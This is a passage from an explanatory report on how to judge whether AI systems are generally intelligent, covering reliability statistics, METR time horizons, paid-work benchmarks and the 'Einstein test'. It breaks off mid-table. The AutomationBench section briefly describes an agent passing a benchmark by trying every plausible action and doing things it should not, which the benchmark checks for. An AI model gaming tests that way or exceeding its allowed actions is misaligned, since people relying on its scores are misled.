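A system may also pass a test of the floor because the testers did not run it often enough. Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* attempts without failing is:

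(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers who see no failures in *n* runs can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean runs rule out failure rates above 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%, because a system that fails once in 200 attempts on average has a 22% chance of completing 300 without an error.

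Low failure rates matter because many jobs have many steps. For each failure rate, the table shows how many clean runs it takes to rule out a higher one, and how often a system with exactly that rate would complete 100 steps without failing.

| Failure rate per step | Clean runs needed | Chance of 100 steps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 300 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 90% |
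| 0.01% | 30,000 | 99% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time would fail at nearly two-thirds of jobs with 100 steps, assuming any mistake ruins the job. If the system notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, its effective failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and it completes 90% of the jobs. People get through long jobs largely by catching their own errors, so a low rate of uncorrected mistakes is a better standard than a low rate of mistakes overall.

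Testers must also vary the runs. If a model reads the same neon sign correctly 300 times, they learn only that it can read that sign, so they need a new sign each time to test whether it can read signs in general. Even a perfect score on DeepMind's test would cover only 136 families, so the model might still fail up to about 2% of similar ones.

DeepMind's test also likely exaggerates how often models fail at everyday questions, because the researchers discarded questions that all five earlier models got right every time. Some of the remaining questions may have been kept only because of random errors. Five models with four attempts each give 20 answers per question. If each answer had a 1% chance of being wrong at random, about 18% of ordinary questions would get at least one wrong answer (1 − 0.99²⁰) and could be included without exposing any real weakness.

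### Comparing machine errors with human ones

If the minimum standard for easy tasks were perfect reliability, no person would meet it. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many university students answer that the ball costs ten cents, although it costs five. Most people also judge two lines of equal length to be unequal when one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has arrow tails.

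People also made mistakes on DeepMind's questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four independent raters answered each original question correctly, and that raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If all four answered every question, one of the four was wrong on about 37% of them. The raters made errors about four times as often as Astra. If the floor only requires a system to make errors no more often than people do, the top five models appear to meet it.

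That comparison favours the machines in some ways. Raters who lose nothing by a wrong answer may hurry, like the Omniglot participants who had no reward for accuracy. The raters' figure covers one attempt at the original questions, while the main score for models covers repeated attempts at four variants. A person who made random errors at the raters' rate would get all 16 answers right only 21% of the time. But people might do much better, because someone who has worked out how to read one neon sign will probably read the next three correctly.

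Comparing how often people and machines err isn't enough, because two workers with the same error rate can have very different weaknesses. Suppose each gets 2% of invoices wrong. One makes occasional typing errors and corrects them on a second look. The other gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong, however often she checks, because she lacks a skill. She could not do a job that involved only those invoices.

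Astra's errors look more like the second worker's. They are rare overall but recur on the same types of question, as they would if an ability were missing. A better version of the floor would therefore require that there be no type of question that nearly everyone answers correctly, at least on a second look, but that the system keeps getting wrong in new versions. This would still detect a missing ability without penalizing random slips or common illusions.

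It would not excuse every harmless failure. A colour-blind adult might always get the neon sign question wrong, along with any variant that used the same colours. This would not show that he lacked general intelligence, because he has trouble seeing the colours, not thinking about them.

### Poor sight or poor reasoning

Many of the remaining machine errors may have a similar cause. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 316 of the 544 questions include an image and that visual perception errors account for 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths make up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects another 23%.

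A person can move their eyes to whatever part of a picture matters, but a model receives the picture as a set of numbers, and small details may be lost in the conversion. If the colour of one thin letter is lost, reasoning cannot recover it. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved answers far less on visual questions than on text and symbols, as one would expect if the information were missing from the start.

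However, some evidence suggests that poor vision is not the only cause of these errors. When Artificial Analysis gave models tools for inspecting images and running code, the models often answered wrongly even after extensive inspection. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one percentage point higher (60% to 59%). More inspection evidently does not help much if a model looks in the wrong place or misunderstands what it finds.

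Testers could separate the two causes by asking the same question in text. They could list the letters on the neon sign with their colours and ask for the third letter of each word. If the model answered correctly, it had misread the picture, and if it still failed, it had trouble following the instruction. Testers could also show people the picture at the resolution the model receives. If people could no longer read the sign, the original comparison was unfair.

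Some visual tasks fall between recognizing objects and deliberate reasoning. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) proposes a test of what it calls intuitive visual reasoning, in which a person draws a quick conclusion from circumstantial evidence, such as inferring from wet umbrellas by a door that it is raining outside. A model that named every object in the picture but missed the rain would be failing at inference rather than recognition. The test requires free-form answers, because a model can often pass a multiple-choice test by eliminating unlikely options.

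Whether poor sight should count against generality depends on the definition. If a general system must match people on every intellectual task, one that cannot read signs falls short, because it will fail at some work that people do on a screen. But if it can do the same work from a description, its weakness is closer to a sensory disability than to a lack of general intelligence, and Burnell and colleagues' exception for missing senses would apply.

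This excuse doesn't apply to the other 27% of wrong answers, or to failures that DeepMind didn't test for. The test's questions have clear answers and each takes a single reply, whereas real requests are often vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is a reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but it concerns the model that came top of DeepMind's test. Mowshowitz had thought that models were past this problem. If he is right that it has returned, gaps can reopen, and a search that found none in one model would have to be repeated for the next.

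### One counterexample against any number of successes

The residual-gap criterion makes a claim about every possible task:

There is no task that nearly everyone finds easy and the system finds hard.

However many tests a system passes, one genuine counterexample would still refute this claim. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software when he wrote that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. It is therefore much easier to show that a system is not yet an AGI than to show that it is.

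A failure is a genuine counterexample only if it recurs in new versions of the task and people rarely make it. A single wrong answer isn't enough. If a system errs at random once in 10,000 answers and the public tries 100,000 prompts, people will find about ten mistakes and post them online. The same effort would catch any person in a few absurd errors.

A search that finds no gaps can be good evidence that none remain, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find a gap if one existed. A few days of testing would expose a system that has no memory of the previous day, while a failure that requires an unusual combination of circumstances could go undetected for years.

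The criterion also doesn't cover tasks that people find hard. Becoming a good surgeon takes years, so a system that could never learn to be one could still meet the criterion. A system might therefore have no residual gap and still not meet the definition of AGI, which includes everything people can learn.

### What happened when earlier gaps closed

Researchers have announced several gaps that later systems closed. How each one closed matters as much as the fact that it did.

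| Earlier gap | How it closed | What this showed |
|---|---|---|
| The grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in the offline contest | Entrants built systems specially for the puzzles | Special methods can replace a general ability |
| The games of ARC-AGI-3 | Models improved, and a different harness kept their reasoning | Part of the gap came from the conditions of the test |
| Programs in awkward languages such as Brainfuck | Models could save files, run code and generate programs with Python | Much of the difficulty was a lack of tools |
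| The elementary questions that models got wrong in spring 2026 | The best new models get nearly all of them right on one attempt, but not every time | A gap can shrink to an inconsistency before it disappears |

After each of these results, researchers still had another gap to report. The results also show that a gap may close for reasons that have little to do with generality, so counting closed gaps is a poor way to measure how close a system is to AGI. How long each gap lasts is more informative. The gap on the first ARC test lasted about five years, and the gap on ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months.

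Some of the supposed gaps were in tasks that many people also fail. ARC-AGI-2's puzzles were meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, but the more than 400 people who took the test averaged 60%, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test*. That was far above any model of the time, so the puzzles did expose a difference between average people and machines. However, a system could match that average and still fail two puzzles in five.

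ARC Prize is now exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better at improving itself. Few people would find either easy, so the change could mean that designers are running short of easy tasks that the best models fail. That would be some evidence that the remaining gap is closing. But DeepMind published its questions about neon signs and coffee mugs, which are far simpler than the ARC-AGI-3 games, more than two months after Astra mastered those games. Designers may have missed the remaining gaps in simple perception because they were looking for difficult puzzles.

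### What a fair search would specify

DeepMind has opened the search for remaining gaps to the public. Rojas reports that a contest running until 15 December offers $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise for everyday questions that models still get wrong. The organisers keep 432 of the test's 544 questions private, so developers cannot train on them. A search meant to support a claim of AGI would need further rules, which its organisers should set before it starts.

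| Choice | A fair rule | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who devises the tasks | People from many occupations, independent of the developer, with a payment for each gap | Searchers who share the developer's assumptions or have no reason to persist |
| How long they search | A fixed period, with a record of the hours spent and tasks tried | Treating a brief look as conclusive |
| What access they have | Unlimited use of one unchanged system, with its normal memory and tools | Failures caused by a poor harness, and repairs made during the search |
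| Which people they compare it with | New participants who work in the same format with the same tools | Tasks that seem easy only to their inventor |
| What counts as a gap | A failure rate well above the human one, in fresh versions of the task | Random slips |

The human comparison needs many people per task because, as with AI systems, a perfect record in a small sample is compatible with a high failure rate. If all four raters answer a question correctly, the share of people who would get it wrong could still be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. To conclude with the same confidence that at least 95% of people can do a task, testers need about 60 people to try it and all succeed. With four raters per question, DeepMind can show that its questions are easy on average, but not that any particular question is easy.

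The developer's freedom to change the system is a harder problem. A company could collect the failures, train the model on thousands of similar questions, and invite the searchers back. If they then found new failures just as quickly, the training would have fixed only individual weaknesses. If they needed far longer, and the new failures were rarer and stranger, the system would probably have become more general. Researchers could compare successive models by recording the hours needed to find each gap, though no search could prove that none remained.

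The length of the search also limits which gaps it can find. Two days is enough to notice that a colleague has forgotten a name. But a colleague who learns a job quickly and then never gets better at it may look normal for months, so a three-week contest would miss the problem.

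## Performance at paid work and on long tasks

Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. This criterion looks harder to cheat than an exam because people pay for far more kinds of task than any test designer would think of, and customers usually notice bad work. However, applying it requires someone to decide what to count.

### What "most economically valuable work" could mean

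In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 35 work entirely at a computer and earn $100,000 each, 45 do physical work and earn $40,000 each, and 20 do some of both and earn $60,000 each. An AI system outperforms all 35 computer workers and nobody else.

| What is counted | Share the system covers | Is that "most"? |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 35% | No |
| Wages | 54% | Yes |
| Workers, leaving out purely physical jobs | 64% | Yes |

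The charter does not specify which of these counts to use. It also refers to "systems" in the plural, so hundreds of specialised programs could meet the definition together. The word "outperform" is also unclear for some jobs. Chess engines beat every grandmaster, but sponsors still pay grandmasters because audiences want to watch people play.

The result also depends on which year's jobs are counted. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Tractors and combine harvesters now outperform people at much of that work, but nobody calls them intelligent. Jobs that machines can do cheaply also tend to pay less, so the work that stays valuable is often work that machines cannot yet do. Without a fixed date, the threshold could keep rising as AI improves. Using the jobs of 2026 would prevent this, but would leave out every job created later.

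Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, avoids some of these choices by defining AGI more narrowly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he asks whether an AI is "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Even by this standard, he judges Claude Fable 5.2 to be only "almost" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

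### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the companies' agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so for several years a large contract depended on someone being able to tell when that had happened. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the companies' attempts to define when AGI would count as achieved.

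The first known threshold was financial. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement set it at the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. An auditor could check this figure more easily than the charter's wording, but profit is a weak measure of intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising. A general system could also miss the figure if competition from equally good systems kept prices low.

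In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not give the definition of AGI that the panel would apply.

The agreement of 27 April 2026 replaced the threshold with dates. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, and OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030. These payments are subject to a total cap and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, adds that OpenAI may offer all its services through any cloud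 provider. Neither company's rights therefore depended on whether OpenAI's president was correct when he welcomed "the AGI era" in September 2026.

### METR's time horizon

Some researchers measure the difficulty of work by how long it takes people, without asking what it is worth. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. METR calculates it in four steps:

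1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people need two, four and eight hours, the result is four hours (the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8).
2. The AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

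The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours and a *k* of 1, the curve gives these predictions:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 89% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
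| 32 hours | 20% |

Its 80% horizon is only two hours, and its 99% horizon is about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people eight hours. The agent itself usually needs less time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it always failed are more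 useful for judging generality, because repeated failure may indicate a missing ability.

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI could do every job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people read the rising graph of time horizons as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers.

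### Estimates for 2026

Early in 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks, and published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to the start of 2026, it had doubled about every six and a half months.

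The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the length of the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method tried. METR's averages of human task times leave out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

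Long tasks are especially hard to time because few experts will spend weeks on a test. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest and used estimates for the rest. The set also had few tasks that the newest models could not do. If an agent succeeds at almost everything, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond the data, and small changes in the fitted curve greatly change the estimate.

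Time horizons are much shorter on tasks that people do for their employers than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons estimated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how the same models perform at research work inside the companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

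That comparison has two weaknesses. First, Naam derived his estimates from Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, because METR had not measured those models on its own tasks. Second, some real requests may be impossible, an objection he discusses, and the 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If 10% of requests were impossible, the imaginary agent in the table would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its horizon would fall from two hours to one. If 19% were impossible, it would fall to six minutes. Even so, his result agrees with METR's finding that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. In 2025 METR examined code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 tasks. The code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use, often because documentation or further tests were missing.

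### Whether any length would mark generality

If the horizon is now 40 hours and continues to double every 3.6 months, it will reach four working weeks in about seven months and a working year in about 20. Neither length is a natural boundary. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI barely changes between two and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Week-long and month-long tasks may likewise be similar in difficulty or very different.

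A narrow system can also have a very long horizon in its own field. Before AlphaFold, a researcher could spend years working out the shape of one protein. AlphaFold predicts many such shapes within minutes, so its horizon for that task is years long, but it can do little else. A horizon can understate general ability too, since an excellent nurse who has never written a program would have a horizon of almost zero on METR's tasks.

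Success on long tasks is still some evidence of generality, because a long project requires abilities that a short one does not. Someone who spends a month repairing a complex program has to remember which repairs failed and why. For this reason METR counts only tasks that nobody could easily divide. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Real projects can often be divided easily, so they don't qualify. According to AI Productivity, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra thinks the idea of a time horizon "starts to break down" above 100 hours. In its summary of her view, a month-long software project is usually dozens of smaller tasks that several agents could do at once.

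The kind of work may matter more than its length. METR's new task set includes tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Most adults could not design a useful AI evaluation either, so failing to do so is poor evidence that a model is only near-general. The scoring result is better evidence because people did the same task, though how much it shows depends on whether those people were philosophers.

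### Four tests based on paid work

Other researchers start from what people are paid to do and ask whether an AI can produce the same results.

| Test | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 pieces of work from 44 occupations | GPT-5.5: 84.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Manus: 2.5% (October 2025) |
| Agents' Last Exam | 1,490 professional tasks from 55 fields | GPT-6 Astra: 59.3% |
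| AutomationBench | Office procedures across several applications | GPT-6 Astra: 41.4% |

OpenAI released the GDPval benchmark in September 2025. The benchmark covers occupations that people do mainly at a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience supplied tasks from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human one without knowing which was which.

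The score is the share of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. *LLM Benchmark Watch* reports a score of 84.9% for GPT-5.5. A system that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anyone, so even a system with a perfect score might not meet the charter's definition. Newer models do not always score higher. MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI agents, reports that Astra regressed on this test.

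The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. Its projects came from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. They include animation, architecture, game design and data analysis, and took people about 29 hours on average. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. That result is more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about today's models.

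GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of comparisons with professionals' work on GDPval but completed only 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index projects. GDPval's tasks are shorter, come with the background material a worker needs, and mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, which often produce a film or a three-dimensional model. The measured share of work that a system can do therefore depends heavily on which jobs the test designers include and how much preparation they do for the system.

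Agents' Last Exam covers a wider range of occupations. More than 250 specialists helped build it from the US government's classification of jobs, according to Clauday's *Agents' Last Exam*. When it appeared in 2026, the best combination of model and harness passed 26.2% of the tasks, and the average on the hardest group was 2.6%. Scores exceeded 60% in agriculture and computational mathematics but were below 30% in education and visual media. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 59.3% for Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI ran these tests itself, so some of the rise since the first results may come from a different harness.

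*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests whether an agent can carry out an office procedure, such as one that involves a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging service. The procedures are based on patterns in the work that customers do with Zapier, a service that connects business applications. The agent has to find the right functions in each application, enter the correct data there, and follow a policy document. According to Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, a program then checks the final state of the simulated applications, including whether the agent did anything it should not have done. This stops an agent from succeeding by trying every plausible action.

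*What AutomationBench Says About AI Work* (Mostly Serious, 2026) reports that the best score on AutomationBench was 9.9% in April 2026. Astra reached 41.4% by September. As on CL-bench, one mistake can fail an otherwise correct piece of work, so a score in this range does not mean that Astra gets most details wrong. OpenAI gives no human score for this test or for Agents' Last Exam, so the results don't show how far Astra is from an ordinary office worker.

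### What the failures consist of

The Remote Labor Index has the most detailed record of failures, though for older systems. Evaluators found poor quality in about 46% of the rejected work and missing or incomplete parts in about 36%. About 18% had damaged or unusable files, and 15% had inconsistencies, such as a house that looked different from one picture to the next. Some projects had several of these faults. A freelancer would have noticed many of these faults by opening the finished file, so part of the systems' weakness was in checking their work.

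Epoch AI tested newer models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and the staff judged the results by the standards they apply to each other (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting about 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

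Hong and colleagues think these tasks are more realistic than most benchmarks because a model has to gather its own background information and use several tools. But the tasks are few and come from one small organisation of specialists. Most office workers would not meet Epoch AI's standard for a research article, so the result shows that the models cannot replace Epoch AI's staff, but not that they lack an ability most people have.

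### Ng's Turing-AGI Test

In January 2026, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, proposed a test that would make it harder to prepare for particular tasks. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, a judge designs several days of work for either a machine or a skilled professional. Each has a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software. The judge might first train the candidate as a call-centre operator, then give it feedback as it takes calls. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional.

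The candidates don't know the job in advance, so the test includes some learning as well as existing skill. Ng thinks a contest that every system failed would also be useful, because it would correct exaggerated claims about AGI.

A single trial is weak evidence, because the judge might happen to choose a job that a near-general system can learn. A system that could learn four jobs in five would pass one randomly chosen trial 80% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. Call-centre work is also an obvious choice for companies training models, so judges would need to choose less predictable jobs. An ordinary adult with two days of training would probably do worse than an experienced operator, so to avoid failing a true AGI, the judge should compare the machine with people who receive the same training and have no earlier experience of the job.

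### Passing one occupation at a time

A near-general system could meet the economic definition if its developer trained it for one occupation after another. The US government's standard list has 867 occupations. A company that added one a day, and had suitable robots for the physical ones, would cover more than half by count in less than 15 months. The result might resemble the imagined office system.

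Developers train models for particular kinds of work. OpenAI writes that Astra received "targeted training for professional environments". Prime Intellect, which sells tools for training models, describes turning AutomationBench into practice environments for reinforcement learning, though this does not show that OpenAI used them. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, scores rose from 18.1% to 41.4% on AutomationBench but only from 53.6% to 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. Either practice on similar office procedures or a general improvement in using software could explain the larger gain on AutomationBench.

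Training for many occupations might also make a system more general. In experiments by Raventós and colleagues, small networks trained on enough different rules began to solve problems that followed unfamiliar rules. An investigator could look for a similar effect by recording how much training each occupation requires. If the four-hundredth occupation takes as much training as the first, the developer is probably adding skills one by one, but if it takes far less, the system has learned something that carries over to new work.

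### Able to do the work but not hired

An observer who judges a system by the work it does in the economy will underestimate its abilities. A law may require a pharmacist to approve each prescription, however accurate the system is, and a firm may take years to reorganise its records so that an agent can use them. Hong and colleagues note that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than the list of benchmarks on which it beats people, although they attribute part of the difference to weaknesses in the benchmarks.

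Cost is another obstacle, since many tasks are not worth the price of a model like Fable 5.2, as *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper criticizes GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of jobs. GDPx instead covers 11 fields in which the best models should have the most effect, such as chip design and finance, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for investors who want to follow the progress of the leading models, but it makes GDPx a poor test of generality because it omits the ordinary work in which a gap could go unnoticed.

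Controlled trials avoid these false fails because they measure whether a system can do a job, even if nobody would hire it. But they can miss faults that no examiner thought to check, which customers would complain about in real employment.

### Learning a job that did not exist

One proposed fix is to measure how quickly a system learns a job created after its training ended. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940, so a system that could do every job of 1940 but learn no others could not have done most of the work of 2018.

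An investigator could run such a trial by giving the system and a group of human beginners the same instruction and feedback, then counting how many corrected cases each needs to reach a fixed standard. If people need 40 and the system needs 60, the system learns about two-thirds as efficiently as they do. The office system, which needs ten thousand, would learn only 0.4% as efficiently, so it would clearly fail this test even though it would meet the economic definition.

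New jobs usually include some familiar tasks, though. Installing solar panels combines roofing with electrical work, so a system already trained in both would have little left to learn. Investigators could instead invent a job with fictional products, unfamiliar software and its own rules, as Liu and colleagues invented a language. They could then control how much was new, but no real customer would depend on the results. Ng's test could use either kind of job. The judge would choose work newer than the system, compare the system with beginners, and record how much instruction each needed and how well each performed at the end.

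## Inventing concepts nobody has supplied

A judge who trains a system for an unfamiliar job supplies the ideas the job depends on. Under the invention criterion, a general system can also form new explanatory ideas that no teacher, manual or set of examples has given it, while a near-general system can learn such ideas only after somebody else has had them.

In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis invented a concept to explain deaths in a Vienna maternity clinic. Women who gave birth in the clinic, which was run by doctors, died of fever far more often than women in a neighbouring clinic run by midwives, and no existing theory explained why. Then a colleague died with similar symptoms after a knife cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis supposed that doctors were carrying invisible matter from corpses on their hands, a cause that other doctors with the same figures had not thought of. He made them wash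 in a chlorine solution, and the clinic's death rate fell from about 11% in 1846 to just over 1% in 1848.

### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much harder version at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911, then test whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he has also said an AI should produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, and that solving an equation or a conjecture isn't enough.

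The 1911 date makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein had published one of his central ideas, the equivalence principle, in 1907. It says that gravity and acceleration have the same effects on everything inside a closed lift. Someone in the lift cannot tell whether it is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space, because in both cases the floor presses on their feet and a dropped coin falls. Mathematicians had also been studying curved spaces since 1854. A model would start with all of this, so it would have to add something to count as "arriving".

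| What the model produces | When Einstein had it | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| The equivalence principle | 1907 | No, the training text contains it |
| Gravity as a curvature of space and time | 1912 | Yes, as the main new idea |
| Equations relating the curvature to matter and energy | 1915 | Yes, as the complete theory |
| Correct figures for starlight and for Mercury's orbit | 1915 | Only together with the theory |

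Starlight gives a grader a useful number to check. In 1911 Einstein predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by an angle of

2*GM* ÷ (*c*²*R*)

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *c* is the speed of light, and *M* and *R* are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to about 0.9 seconds of arc. The finished theory has a 4 in place of the 2 and gives 1.75. A model that answers 0.9 may only be repeating its training text, while one that derives 1.75 has gone beyond it.

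Matching a measurement isn't enough without a theory that explains it, though. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall matched the observed orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law of gravity from 2 to 2.00000016. His change didn't explain the discrepancy, and it later proved inconsistent with the motion of the Moon.

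*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version, in which a system tries to rediscover any of several known breakthroughs, such as evolution or quantum mechanics. The system can ask for experiments, but it gets results only for those that were possible at the time. This is fairer than asking for a theory from books alone, since scientists can usually test their guesses.

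### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, set an earlier cut-off and a harder task. He trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis, or GPT-1900, on text from before 1900, and hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The text came from library collections and American newspapers, according to AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?*. Hla then trained the model further on old physics books. He also used reinforcement learning to train one version to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for certain observations, according to his notes on that version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*.

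One of these observations was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but does not make each one leave faster. Bluer light does. This is puzzling if light is a wave, because a stronger wave should push harder. Einstein's explanation in 1905 was that light arrives in packets, each with an energy proportional to its frequency:

*E* = *hf*

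Blue light has a higher frequency than red, so each packet gives an electron more energy, while brighter light simply contains more packets.

张 (Zhang, 2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarises a September report in *Nature* on how the model did. When Hla described the photoelectric effect, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's packets, but it doesn't explain the effect without linking energy to frequency, and the model did not develop the idea. Hla also gave it the lift thought experiment. It mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics texts with little sign that it understood how the phenomena were related.

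Even the near-hit is weak evidence of invention. Hla chose the observations, so the model did not have to notice that they mattered. The reinforcement learning may also have steered the model towards modern physics, because anyone who scores answers with modern physics in mind will favour those that resemble it. Text from after the cutoff is another possible source of modern ideas, as it was for talkie, the model trained on pre-1931 text. Hla acknowledges in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* that his standard base model included some data from after 1900, and describes a separate version trained without it.

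The failures are weak evidence too, because the model is tiny. Multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens gives a rough measure of its training compute. The table's figures for talkie come from Levine and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Computing, relative to Hla's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 1 |
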